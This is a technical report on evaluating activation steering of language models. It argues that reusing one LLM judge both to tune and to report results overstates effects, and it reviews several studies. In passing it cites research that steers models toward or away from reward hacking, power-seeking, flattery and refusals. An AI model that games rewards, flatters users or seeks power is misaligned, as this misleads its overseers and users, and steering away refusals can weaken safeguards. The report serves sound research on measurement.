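# Using separate measures to tune and to certify activation steering

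## What activation steering is and where a score enters it

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it generates text, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. Researchers have used it to make models more or less sycophantic, to induce or suppress refusals, to hold replies to a format, and to shift tone. It is one branch of representation engineering, the wider practice of reading and editing concepts in a model's activations. The literature is recent and large. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) covered more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* and counted over 100 released within a single year.

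Every steering edit has settings that researchers must choose. They usually try many, score the text the model produces with each, and keep the one that scores best. They often then use the same scorer to produce the number in the results table. How much readers can trust that number depends on which choices the scorer had already influenced.

### The edit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The hidden state after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token, so changing a hidden state halfway through the layers affects the words the model produces.

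Steering makes that change by addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, which has the same dimension as h, and α is the steering strength, a single number.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tests twenty target behaviours, one of which is answering in emoji when nothing in the prompt asks for them. The test questions for this behaviour are bland, such as what helps when feeling stuck. When the steering strength α is zero, the model answers in ordinary prose. As α rises, emoji should start to appear, and past some point the reply is liable to collapse into a row of symbols. A negative α steers the model away from emoji.

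Hidden states differ in typical size across layers and models, so the same α can make a small change at one layer and a large one at another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the hidden state it is added to. Steering also assumes that "emoji-heavy" corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of hidden states. The evidence for this is decent but partial. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, judge that the evidence that some features are linear is much stronger than the evidence that all are.

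### Building the vector

The common recipe is a mean difference. Take a set of questions and run each through the model twice, once with an instruction to answer in an emoji-heavy style and once with a neutral instruction. Record the hidden state at the same layer and position both times, subtract, and average over the N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the two recorded states for pair i. Subtraction cancels most of what the two runs share, such as the topic and the chat formatting, and leaves (one hopes) the emoji part. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made the pairs as tight as they could. Both members are the same multiple-choice question, and only the answer letter at the end differs.

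There are three main alternatives:

- A probe direction is the weight vector of a small classifier that has learned to tell emoji-heavy activations from plain ones.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites hidden states as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary; the researcher picks the entry that seems to stand for emoji and uses its direction.
- An optimised vector comes from gradient descent, which adjusts v until the model assigns higher probability to emoji-heavy replies, or until it earns more reward, as in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025).

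None of these specifies which texts to run or which token's hidden state to read, and the choice affects the success rate considerably. With the rest of the pipeline fixed, Ye and colleagues got an average success rate of 0.476 when they read the last token of a prompt that contained the instruction and no answer, and 0.198 when they averaged over the tokens of an answer that already displayed the behaviour.

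### What does the scoring

In this report, an instrument is whatever assigns the scores. Steering papers use about seven kinds, which differ first in what they score.

A probe takes activations as input, not text. If it is applied to the steered model at or above the edited layer, it may detect the added vector even if the text contains no emoji. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by passing the finished text through the unsteered model and probing the activations there. Even when a probe detects a concept well, that is weak evidence that its direction will steer well. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, probes and mean differences detected concepts about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.940 and 0.942 respectively, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Used as steering vectors, the probe directions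 averaged 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the mean differences averaged 0.239.

Multiple-choice probability also needs no generated text. The researcher offers the model two answers, say an emoji-laden one and a plain one, and computes e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻)), where z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's raw scores for the two options. This takes little compute and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but a model that picks the emoji-laden answer may still write plain prose in open-ended generation.

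Three automatic methods can score the output: output classifiers, LLM judges and string matching. An output classifier is a model trained on a fixed set of labels; *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a reply as successful when an emotion classifier scores the target emotion above 0.5. An LLM judge is a language model with a scoring rubric in its prompt. Because a rubric can be written for any behaviour, judges have become the default for behaviours that have no ready-made classifier. Ye and colleagues use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to judge, yes or no, whether the text both shows the target behaviour and stays readable. Wu and colleagues ask for separate scores for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, then take the harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. String matching is the crudest method;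 for emoji, it would be a script that counts emoji characters.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule. In steering work, benchmarks are mostly used to check what the edit should leave unchanged, such as general knowledge, which is tested with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores can also come from people. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), participants rated the emotion in steered texts and how comprehensible the texts were, both on a scale from 0 to 7.

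### The points where a score shapes the intervention

The obvious point is the sweep over strengths, but scores can enter well before it and well after.

Scores can enter when the source texts are selected. A model sometimes ignores an instruction, such as one to answer in emoji, and those replies have to be removed. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses an LLM judge to remove them from the 500 candidate replies in each group. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) trains an optimised vector on passages labelled as reward hacking, after a second round of LLM judging to check the labels. In both cases, the judge's verdicts affect the vector before anyone sets the steering strength.

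With sparse autoencoders, the next step is to choose a dictionary entry. Wu and colleagues pick the one whose activation best separates labelled examples. Ye and colleagues shortlist entries that are active across the source texts, steer with each, and record the best performer, so the choice depends on how the steered output is judged. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that entries chosen for their effect on the model's output steer much better than entries chosen for what activates them.

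The experimenter then chooses a layer and token position. Hundia and colleagues try 22 layers at five strengths, which makes 110 steered runs for each behaviour, and Ye and colleagues try four layers to read from and four to write to. Some recent methods choose the layer without using output scores. *TopoSteer* (2026) ranks layers by the geometry of the activations used to build the vector, and Hundia and colleagues test a simpler index of how well the two sets of activations separate. But Hundia and colleagues still use a GPT-4o-mini judge to pick the strength in their open-ended experiments.

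Raising the steering strength α usually improves one score and worsens another. Steering harder toward emoji, for example, eventually makes replies less coherent. Hundia and colleagues discard any setting at which the judge finds more than a handful of 32 replies disfluent, then take the highest behaviour score among the rest. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the strength at which a coherence score reaches 80 and reports the trait score there. In both cases the fluency or coherence score helps set α, even if it is not the main reported result. A score can also determine whether to steer at all. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) steer only for instructions where at least one layer improved the validation score.

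A score can also enter at two points that are harder for readers to see. The first is when researchers rewrite prompts and source texts after a disappointing first try. Papers mention this in passing, if at all. Hundia and colleagues say in a footnote that they first built their contrasting texts another way and found the result poorly suited to their behaviours. Such rewriting is not improper, but if a judge's scores prompted it, those scores helped shape the vector, and a count of settings will not include the abandoned attempt. The second is when researchers choose which method to publish. Ye and colleagues compared five ways of building a vector from the same source texts and the same token, and on one of their models, Gemma-2-9B-IT, the scores ranged from 0.206 to 0.827. They report all five, but a team that reported only the best would have made a selection at least as consequential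 as a layer sweep.

### Tuning and certifying

A tuning instrument is a measure whose scores developers use to build or set the intervention, and a certifying instrument is one whose scores readers get as evidence that the intervention works. The same judge can be both, and an intervention can have several tuning instruments. Raj chooses the layer by multiple-choice probability, and then the strength by the same probability subject to limits on the loss at three benchmarks, so all four measures are tuning instruments. The settled vector, layer and strength together are the operating point, which is frozen if nobody changes it after seeing the certifying scores.

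A score on "held-out" data may still have been used for tuning, so readers need to know what the data were held out from. Panickssery and colleagues held out 50 questions when building their vectors, but ran their layer sweep on those questions.

The distance between the tuning and the certifying evidence comes in four degrees:

1. **Same instrument, same prompts.** The judge scores the emoji model on 100 questions at every setting, and the best of those scores is the reported result.
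2. **Same instrument, new prompts.** The judge picks the setting on 50 questions. The researchers freeze it, and the same judge scores the replies to 50 others.
3. **New instrument for the same behaviour.** The frozen setting answers new questions, and a judge from another developer, or a script that counts emoji, does the scoring.
4. **A different kind of evidence.** People read the replies and say whether they find them emoji-heavy and still readable. Or the model drafts an email or summarises an article, tasks that played no part in tuning, and the researchers check whether the emoji come along.

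Testing on new prompts addresses selection noise, which arises when a setting happens to suit the tuning questions. It doesn't correct errors the judge makes in both tuning and testing. For example, a judge that accepts one smiley at the end of a paragraph as "emoji-heavy" will accept it on new questions too. Rescoring the same outputs with a second judge, as Ye and colleagues did with Gemma-3-27B, can expose the first judge's errors but doesn't address selection noise.

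A new instrument can differ from the old one by a little or a lot. Two language models given the same rubric may well make the same mistakes, and an emoji-counting script differs more from either model than the models do from each other. The fourth degree also tests something somewhat different from the other three. If the emoji disappear when the model summarises an article, the judge may have scored the answers to the original questions correctly, and the vector may work only on a narrow range of tasks.

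### When one instrument is enough

When a user needs replies in lowercase or in valid JSON, a script can check the requirement exactly, so a second measure of it would add nothing. Stolfo and colleagues steer for constraints of this sort and score the results with the official script of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify. The test still needs new prompts, because even an error-free script can give a misleadingly high score on a lucky sample. Stolfo and colleagues therefore used a separate set of prompts to build the vectors and choose the layer. The test also needs an unsteered baseline, because a model can satisfy a constraint by chance, for instance by writing a sentence without commas. With no instruction and no steering, their models satisfied about 10% of the format constraints, and steering raised that to about 30%.

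The exemption covers only the constraint. Stolfo and colleagues added a GPT-4o check on the quality of the replies, since a reply can be perfect JSON and still be useless. For the emoji model, counting emoji is enough if the requirement is three per reply, but the count is only a proxy if the requirement is a readable answer in an emoji-heavy style. A reply that repeats one cat emoji over and over, which Ye and colleagues list as a failure, would easily pass the count.

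## How steering studies choose their settings and report their results

Wehner and colleagues published the broadest counts of how representation engineering papers evaluate their methods. Only 35% of the papers they surveyed report how the edit affects the model's general capabilities. Many papers use an LLM judge, though the survey gives no number, and many others use existing benchmarks, which mostly call for short answers. Most papers test on data similar to the data used to build the steering vector, which Wehner and colleagues think makes the results too optimistic.

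For each paper, Wehner and colleagues recorded the layer, model component and token position of the edit, the evaluation datasets and the number of examples. They did not record how the experimenters chose their settings, so we cannot tell from these counts how often a paper reports the same score that it tuned on. Of 87 papers published before September 2024, 60 aimed mainly to improve the methods, 22 to apply them, and three to evaluate them.

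Wehner and colleagues also counted 83 successful experiments and two failures for the seven concepts that papers steer most often, among them truthfulness, toxicity and refusal. They counted an experiment as successful if steering significantly improved the measure of the concept over the unsteered model. They warn that failed experiments are less likely to be published, and add that neutral investigations often find concepts that resist steering. The high success rate could also come from tuning on the reported measure, or from steering that simply works, and readers can't tell from the tally how much each contributed.

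In their survey, Wehner and colleagues suggest improving steering by building vectors with better scores of the model's output, from an LLM judge, a reward model or people. They also warn that LLM judges used for evaluation are biased and sometimes inaccurate. A team could use the same judge to build its vectors and evaluate its results, and the judge's bias would then affect both. One truthfulness method that the survey describes uses scores to select every reply, by steering at several intensities and keeping the output that a probe rates most truthful.

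### Eight results, coded from their methods

Four recent papers, like those already described, give more detail about selection than the survey's counts do. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argued that sparse autoencoders steer far better than AxBench had suggested. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced the straight steering direction with a curved path. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered a model that writes peer reviews to bring its reviews closer to official ones. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used steering during training to keep a model from picking up unwanted habits.

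| Study | What chose the settings | What reported success | Prompts behind the reported score | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | LLM judge | Same judge | Same | Second LLM judge on the same replies |
| Bhalla and colleagues, four unwanted behaviours | Best of several interventions, probably on the reported score | LLM judge for two behaviours, automatic counts for two | Probably the same | Published sycophancy tests, for one behaviour |
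| Raval and colleagues | Layer: separation of activations. Strength: sweep | Highest answer probability; LLM judge for open-ended traits | Unclear | Activation classifiers |
| Wu and colleagues | Layer: fixed in advance. Strength: LLM judge | Same judge | New: five of ten instructions | Concept detection on labelled text |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Dictionary entry: tags on forum posts. Strength: LLM judge | Same judge | New within each split of 20 instructions | Small student trial of the judge |
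| Ho and colleagues | Layer and strength: exact match with official ratings | Same measure | New: 2,000 papers | Distance from the mean rating; diversity of reviews |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Layer: validation score | IFEval script | New | GPT-4o check of reply quality |
| Bhalla and colleagues, formatting | Probes, dictionary entries and other activation tools | String search | New: a benchmark suite | General accuracy |

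This is a convenience sample of studies with methods explicit enough to code, and most of them are from 2026. It is far too small to estimate a rate for the field, but it does show where studies tend to reuse a tuning measure to report results. Several teams chose a layer or a dictionary entry without scoring any steered text. But Wu and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen, Raval and colleagues, and Ho and colleagues all searched over strengths and reported results on the measure they had searched with. This is understandable, because activations can show where a concept is easy to distinguish, but the right strength depends on the steered text.

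### AxBench: new prompts, same judge

For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions at random from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary user requests, and generate a steered reply to each at every candidate strength. They pick the strength that scores best on five instructions and report its score on the other five. They fix the layers in advance, using two in each of two Gemma models.

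The split prevents noise in the choice of strength from inflating the reported scores, but five replies provide little evidence for choosing a strength. Each of the judge's three scores is 0, 1 or 2, so their harmonic mean can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If one reply goes from complete failure to full marks, the average of five rises by 0.4, which is more than the mean-difference vectors' average score of 0.239. The search must often pick a strength that isn't the best, which lowers the method's reported score. Averaging over 500 concepts per task removes much of the remaining noise.

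The split does not correct the judge's own mistakes, and AxBench also relies on a language model before the search begins. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples by answering instructions in a way that incorporated the concept. The vectors therefore reflect how one language model incorporates a concept, and a language model then grades the result. Bhalla and colleagues did something similar in a test with deliberately planted traits, such as overconfidence and cheerfulness. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the texts used to build the vectors, and GPT-4.1 scored the trait.

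Raval and colleagues had an OpenAI model write pairs of replies, one meant to score 5 to 20 on the trait and the other 90 to 100. An LLM judge later scored the steered replies from 0 to 100. A vector made from such extreme pairs may point toward a caricature of rudeness, and a judge with a similar concept of rudeness may give that caricature a high score. Testing on new prompts doesn't fix this, because the two models' concepts of the trait still overlap.

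### The sparse autoencoder rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen thought that AxBench had underrated sparse autoencoders, and that better labels for the dictionary entries would help. They took their labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For example, an entry active mostly on posts tagged "baseball" was labeled "baseball". After discarding rare tags and entries with little apparent effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches.

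Jørgensen and Hansen then steered Gemma 2 9B with each entry at 20 strengths on 20 instructions, which makes 400 replies per entry. They chose the strength for each entry separately, using the judge's overall rating. The reported score comes from the same 20 instructions, but they used repeated cross-validation, so within any one split the scoring instructions had no influence on the choice of strength. They divided the instructions into four groups, chose the strength on three, scored it on the fourth, and rotated until each group had been used for scoring, and they ran this whole procedure ten times.

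This handles selection noise in the strength about as well as AxBench does, and it uses the data better because fifteen instructions choose the strength instead of five. But different splits can pick different strengths, so the final average describes the procedure for choosing a strength rather than the performance of any one strength. A reader who wants to reuse the edit still has to choose one.

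Better tuning alone could explain why Jørgensen and Hansen got higher scores than AxBench reported, though there is some evidence against this. They say that AxBench applied one strength to all dictionary entries, whereas they tuned each entry. (Wu and colleagues' own description reads more as if AxBench chose a strength for each concept, in which case the protocols differ less.) But Jørgensen and Hansen also evaluated 100 random entries under their old labels, and those scores were largely in line with AxBench's. If tuning were behind the improvement, those entries should have improved too.

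The comparison with prompting was uneven in the other direction, because steering had 20 chances per entry and prompting had only one. GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling the model to work the concept into its answers, the model answered the same 20 instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen averaged the ratings. They describe prompting as having no parameters to select, which is true of their setup, though one could easily write ten prompts per concept and let the judge choose among them. Prompting still came out ahead, and its lead is more convincing because steering had the advantage.

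Jørgensen and Hansen's main comparison is weaker. They report that steering comes close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but they tested steering on popular Stack Exchange tags and took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used its own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the old labels, which they suggest may be because the model understands simpler labels better. Steering may therefore appear closer to LoRA partly because the tags are easier. The gap between steering and prompting on the same tags is better evidence, and it had mostly closed on the judge's concept score alone.

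Jørgensen and Hansen had also used the judge earlier, to tune the labelling method. They adjusted the two most sensitive of its several thresholds by hand, inspecting the results and changing the thresholds a few times to raise the judge's concept score. They did this at one layer and on seven of their eleven forums, and held out a second layer and the other four forums. For a reader worried about selection, the results from the second layer deserve the most weight.

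The same judge scored those results. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for judge errors and found several replies that matched or nearly matched the label but received a concept score of 0. They also ran a small trial with students, which showed no clear bias toward one steering method.

### Reporting the top of the curve

Raval and colleagues steer along a curved path instead of adding a fixed vector. They map the hidden state into a space where the path becomes straight, take a step along it, and map the result back. They chose the layer by how well it separates the two sets of activations, and the shape of the curve by how accurately the mapping reconstructs those activations, so neither choice depends on what the steered model writes.

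For traits such as power-seeking, Raval and colleagues swept over the steering strength α, plotted the probability that the model picks the answer matching the trait, and reported the maximum. On Llama 3.2 1B, the largest gain for power-seeking was 47 percentage points with the curved method and 16 with the linear one. Reporting the maximum favours a curve that jumps about over one that climbs smoothly, even though both methods are shown at their best point. The experimenters also identified the best strength only by looking at the result. An appendix mentions selection on "validation performance", but the datasets are divided into training and evaluation parts, so it is unclear which questions were used to choose the strength and which to calculate the reported figure.

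They used an LLM judge for four other traits, which need open-ended replies: humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness. The results look quite different there:

| | Curved method better | Linear method better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four traits on two models | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| LLM judge, four other traits on two models | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The traits changed along with the instrument, so we can't tell whether the maximum caused the difference. It is also possible, as Raval and colleagues suggest, that the activations for different traits have different shapes. A judge's scores for power-seeking in open-ended replies would have helped to decide between these explanations.

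They did add another measure, classifiers trained on activations, and found that it broadly agreed with the judge. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the classifiers use activations from the last layer of the steered model, well above the edit, and may be detecting the edit itself.

### A best-of-several result and a redesign

Bhalla and colleagues apply steering during preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and tends to learn whatever distinguishes them, including traits nobody meant to teach. If a steering vector already supplies an unwanted trait during training, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it, and the trait should be weaker once the vector is removed. They compare this method with filtering the data, changing the reward, and asking for the trait in the training prompt.

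In one set of experiments, they tried to prevent four behaviours: flattery in answers to physics questions, questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question comes from, and made-up links in replies on sensitive topics. For each behaviour, they chart scores for the model before preference training, after ordinary preference training, and with the best-performing intervention. GPT-5.5 scored the first two behaviours on a scale from 1 to 7, and automatic counts measured the other two. They don't define "best", but it presumably means best on the charted score.

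Choosing a setting this way biases the results in its favour. Even so, while all four behaviours declined on average, only the drop in made-up links was statistically significant. The bias makes the three non-significant results more credible than the significant one, because if the best-looking of several settings can't be distinguished from noise, one chosen more fairly would be unlikely to do better.

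Selection was less visible in Bhalla and colleagues' refusal experiments, which aimed to make models refuse harmful requests more often without refusing harmless ones. They left out the prompting method because they could not get consistent improvements from it. Steering also did poorly at first, when they applied it to the preferred answers. They examined how the trained models responded to a refusal vector at different strengths, concluded that training had counteracted the edit, and switched to steering on the rejected answers, which worked better.

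This is ordinary, sensible research, and the paper reports results for both versions of steering. Still, the refusal results influenced the design of the second version and then served as evidence for it. The experiments cover four models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, which makes it somewhat less likely that the redesign suits only one of them.

### Studies that tune on one thing and report another

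The same paper also contains one of the cleaner separations in the table. To stop a model from overusing bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes, Bhalla and colleagues built interventions from several tools that read activations, including probes and sparse autoencoders. They measured the outcome by searching the replies for the formatting, and they report results for every combination of tool and intervention.

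Using string search, Bhalla and colleagues found that interventions aimed at one kind of formatting often reduced the others as well. Probes would have hidden this, because in the data-filtering experiments a linear probe for a single attribute behaved more like a probe for style in general. If they had used the same probe to score the outcome for bold text, a general loss of formatting would have looked like the removal of bold text alone. With a separate count for each attribute, they could see that sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects, though they also removed less of the formatting overall.

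*Steer Like the LLM* separates tuning from reporting in a simpler way. It chooses the steering strength by coherence, so the trait score it reports was not selected for being the highest.

Ho and colleagues used the same measure for tuning and for their main result, but they tested on separate data and also reported measures they had not tuned on. Their model reads a machine-learning paper and writes a review with a numerical rating. They built the steering vector from 5,000 pairs of reviews, one official and one by the model, and chose the settings on 100 other pairs. Their criterion was exact match, which counts a success when the model's rating equals any of the official reviewers' ratings for that paper. They compared six sets of layers at one strength, then eight strengths at the best-scoring layer, for a total of 13 different settings. They ran the final test three times for each model,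 on 2,000 papers not used in training or tuning.

| Measure on the 2,000 papers | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (used for tuning) | 73.85% | 75.40% |
| Distance from the mean official rating (lower is better) | 1.077 | 1.079 |
| Spread of ratings (higher is more varied) | 2.13 | 2.18 |
| Difference between reviews of one paper (higher is more varied) | 0.1520 | 0.1481 |

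The gain in exact match is probably real, since it appeared on new papers and was several times larger than the variation between runs. Its meaning is less clear, because the model agreed with at least one reviewer more often, but on average its ratings came no closer to the reviewers' mean. Steering also made repeated reviews of the same paper slightly more alike, the opposite of what Ho and colleagues wanted. If they had reported only the measure they tuned on, the edit would have looked like a clear improvement.

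In a second experiment, on a model whose last stage of training used only AI-written reviews, the distance from the mean rating did improve along with exact match. Exact match rose from 72.53% to 73.42%, about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs of the unsteered model. The distance fell from 1.152 to 1.128, about one standard deviation.

The tuning set had only 100 pairs, so each pair counted for one percentage point. One or two pairs could therefore have decided between settings whose true difference was about the size of the final gain. As in AxBench, this makes the chosen setting somewhat arbitrary but does not inflate the result on the new papers.

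Ho and colleagues' exact match and distance from the mean both rely on the official ratings, which reflect disagreement among reviewers and possibly some AI assistance. Neither measures whether the criticisms in a review are correct. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and leave human evaluation of the reviews to future work.

### Why researchers reuse the instrument

The most obvious reason is the amount of evaluation required. AxBench covers 500 concepts at each of four layers, with ten instructions per concept, so a single method at a single strength produces 20,000 replies, each needing three scores. No team will have people read that many, let alone repeat this for every strength and method. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise tuned their thresholds by hand because evaluating every pairing of dictionary entry and label was infeasible.

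Cost is a good reason to use one cheap judge during the search, but a much weaker reason to use only that judge in the results table. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 replies per entry to find a strength. A second judge would need to score only the 20 replies at the chosen strength, or 5% of the total, and human raters could score a sample of those.

Researchers also want their numbers to be comparable with earlier ones. Jørgensen and Hansen maximised the judge's overall rating because Wu and colleagues had done so, and Ho and colleagues used two measures, exact match and distance from the mean, from an earlier reviewing system that they included as a baseline. Scores from a new judge would not have been comparable with the borrowed baselines. This is a sound reason to keep the old score, but researchers can still report another one beside it.

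For some behaviours there is no obvious alternative. Wehner and colleagues point out that it is generally hard to tell whether a model's output has moved toward a concept. A script can count mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, one of AxBench's example concepts, but it can't check whether they fit naturally into the answer, and there are no ready-made classifiers for 500 arbitrary concepts. This reason is weaker for formatting, which string search can check, and for traits that researchers already test with both multiple-choice questions and open-ended replies.

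## Why reusing a judge overstates an effect

Even if a judge's scores are accurate on average at every steering strength, the highest score can overstate the effect. Suppose 14 strengths work equally well and a judge scores a handful of replies at each. The scores will differ by chance, and the highest will go to a strength whose replies happened to do well. A team that reports this score includes that luck in its estimate of the effect.

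*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. When an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if the analyst's method has no bias. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't assume a normal distribution. The recommended option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Because the method has no bias, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the recommended option's must average zero or more.

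Picking the steering strength with the highest judge score is still sensible, but that score can be a poor measure of how well the chosen strength works. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that the naive estimate of the chosen option's value is too optimistic, even though the choice itself isn't a bad one.

### The parts of a winning score

How much of a winning score is real depends on what made the scores differ. For each candidate setting, write:

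score = true effect + judge error + sampling noise

The true effect is what a perfect instrument would measure on unlimited prompts. Judge error is the amount by which this judge overrates or underrates the candidate, and it stays the same however many prompts the judge scores. Sampling noise comes from the particular prompts and replies, so it shrinks as their number grows. Across candidates, the true effects have variance τ², the judge errors have variance β², and the noise has variance σ²/n, where n is the number of prompts and σ² is the noise variance per prompt.

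*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) describes a measurement error that more prompts would not fix. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes ambiguous questions whose right answer is "unknown". Its bias score on these questions depends partly on how often the model gives another answer. A steering vector can therefore lower the score, even on new questions, by making the model say "unknown" more often while its remaining answers stay as biased as before.

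Let S² = τ² + β² + σ²/n be the total variance of the scores, and let k be the number of candidates. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, the winner's expected score is mS above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. Smith and Winkler give m as 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For 14 candidates, m is about 1.70.

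The winner's lead then divides in proportion to the three variances:

mS = mτ²/S + mβ²/S + m(σ²/n)/S

- **mτ²/S is real.** The winner does work this much better than the average candidate.
- **mβ²/S is shared judge error.** The judge overrates the winner by this much, and will do so again.
- **m(σ²/n)/S is selection noise.** The winner was this lucky with its prompts and replies.

The division is proportional because a part that varies widely between candidates can do more to lift one of them to the top. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same rule for language models optimised against a learned score.

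The formula also shows what each kind of re-scoring can remove. If the same judge scores the winner on new prompts, the selection noise averages out and the expected lead falls to m(τ² + β²)/S. If an independent judge scores it on new prompts, the judge error is removed as well and the expected lead falls to mτ²/S. If an independent judge scores the old replies, part of the selection noise remains.

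New prompts remove selection noise only if the setting stays frozen. Raj re-scored frozen settings on separate test questions and never chose a new setting after a failure. Choosing again would have brought the noise back.

### The size of the problem

This example uses k = 14 strengths, with τ = β = 0.10 and σ = 0.5, on a scale from 0 (no reply shows the behaviour) to 1 (every reply does). These values are illustrative and do not come from any steering study, though σ = 0.5 is the largest standard deviation a yes-or-no verdict can have.

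| Prompts per strength | Winner's lead over the average candidate | Real | Judge error | Selection noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | under 0.01 |

With five prompts, S² is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.07, so only a seventh of the lead is real. AxBench (Wu et al.) also chooses among 14 strengths with five instructions, but its reported scores avoid this noise because they come from separate test instructions.

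More prompts improve the choice of strength as well as the estimate. With a perfect instrument, the chosen strength would be 0.17 better than average. With the judge, it is 0.06 better using five prompts and 0.12 better using 500. But the judge error also doubles, from 0.06 to 0.12, because with less noise the choice follows the judge's mistakes more closely. Even with unlimited prompts, judge error would make up half of the chosen strength's measured lead over the average.

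These leads are measured against the average candidate, whereas papers usually report the gain over the unsteered model. If the judge overrates all steered text by the same amount, for example because it gives credit for any emoji at all, the reported gain will be too high. This error doesn't change which strength scores highest, so β² doesn't include it, and new prompts would not remove it.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates with Bayesian methods. Here, this multiplies the winner's lead by τ²/S², reducing it from 0.45 to 0.06. But τ² is hard to estimate. Researchers can estimate the sampling noise from how much scores vary between prompts and subtract it from the spread between candidates. That leaves τ² + β², and they cannot tell from one judge's scores how much of the sum is τ². Separating the two requires a second instrument or an assumption about how good the judge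 is.

Selection noise is easier to demonstrate, and researchers have measured it on ordinary classifiers. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier with only two settings on 13 benchmark datasets. In one procedure, they tuned it once on all the data, then repeatedly split the same data into training and test parts. In the other, they tuned it again for each split, using only the training part. The first procedure gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. The largest gap was on breast cancer data, with error rates of 26.3% for the first procedure and 27.5% for the second. Many of the gaps were about as large as the differences between competing classifiers.

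Cawley and Talbot also show that a measure can be good for choosing settings without being accurate on average. A measure that scores every setting too low by the same amount still ranks the best one first, whereas scores that vary a lot from sample to sample can lead to a bad choice even if they are right on average. A crude script that counts emoji might therefore be better for choosing a steering strength than a more discerning judge applied to only five replies.

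Researchers can over-tune the judge itself. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, adjusted the prompt of a code-quality judge until the judge agreed exactly with the reference scores on 80% of a 15-item subset. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. Some of the drop may be due to the labelling, because engineers had scored the 15 items and a model had labelled the other 39. Still, a team that quotes its judge's agreement with people should say whether it measured that agreement on the items used to write the rubric.

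### Where the assumptions fail

Neighbouring strengths produce similar text, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of this correlation with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that the analyst picks an overestimated option, because at least one estimate is too high. If the errors always match, the chance is 50%, and the winner's estimate is right on average. Fourteen neighbouring strengths may therefore behave more like four or five separate ones, for which m is 1.03 or 1.16.

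This reduces the inflation but doesn't make the lead more trustworthy. If true effects, judge errors and the luck in sampled replies are all correlated to the same degree, their contributions shrink together, and with five prompts still only a seventh of the lead is real. The share could be even lower, because true effects and judge errors probably change smoothly with strength, while the luck in sampled replies may not. Noise would then make up more of the difference between neighbouring strengths.

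Some candidates also have no real chance of being selected, such as a strength so high that the model writes gibberish. When true effects are far apart, the candidate with the highest score is usually the best one, and its score needs less correction. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the 2006 paper gave the expected overestimate as 0.22 standard deviations, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected to 0.54. The overestimate is 0.85 when the three true values are equal and 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

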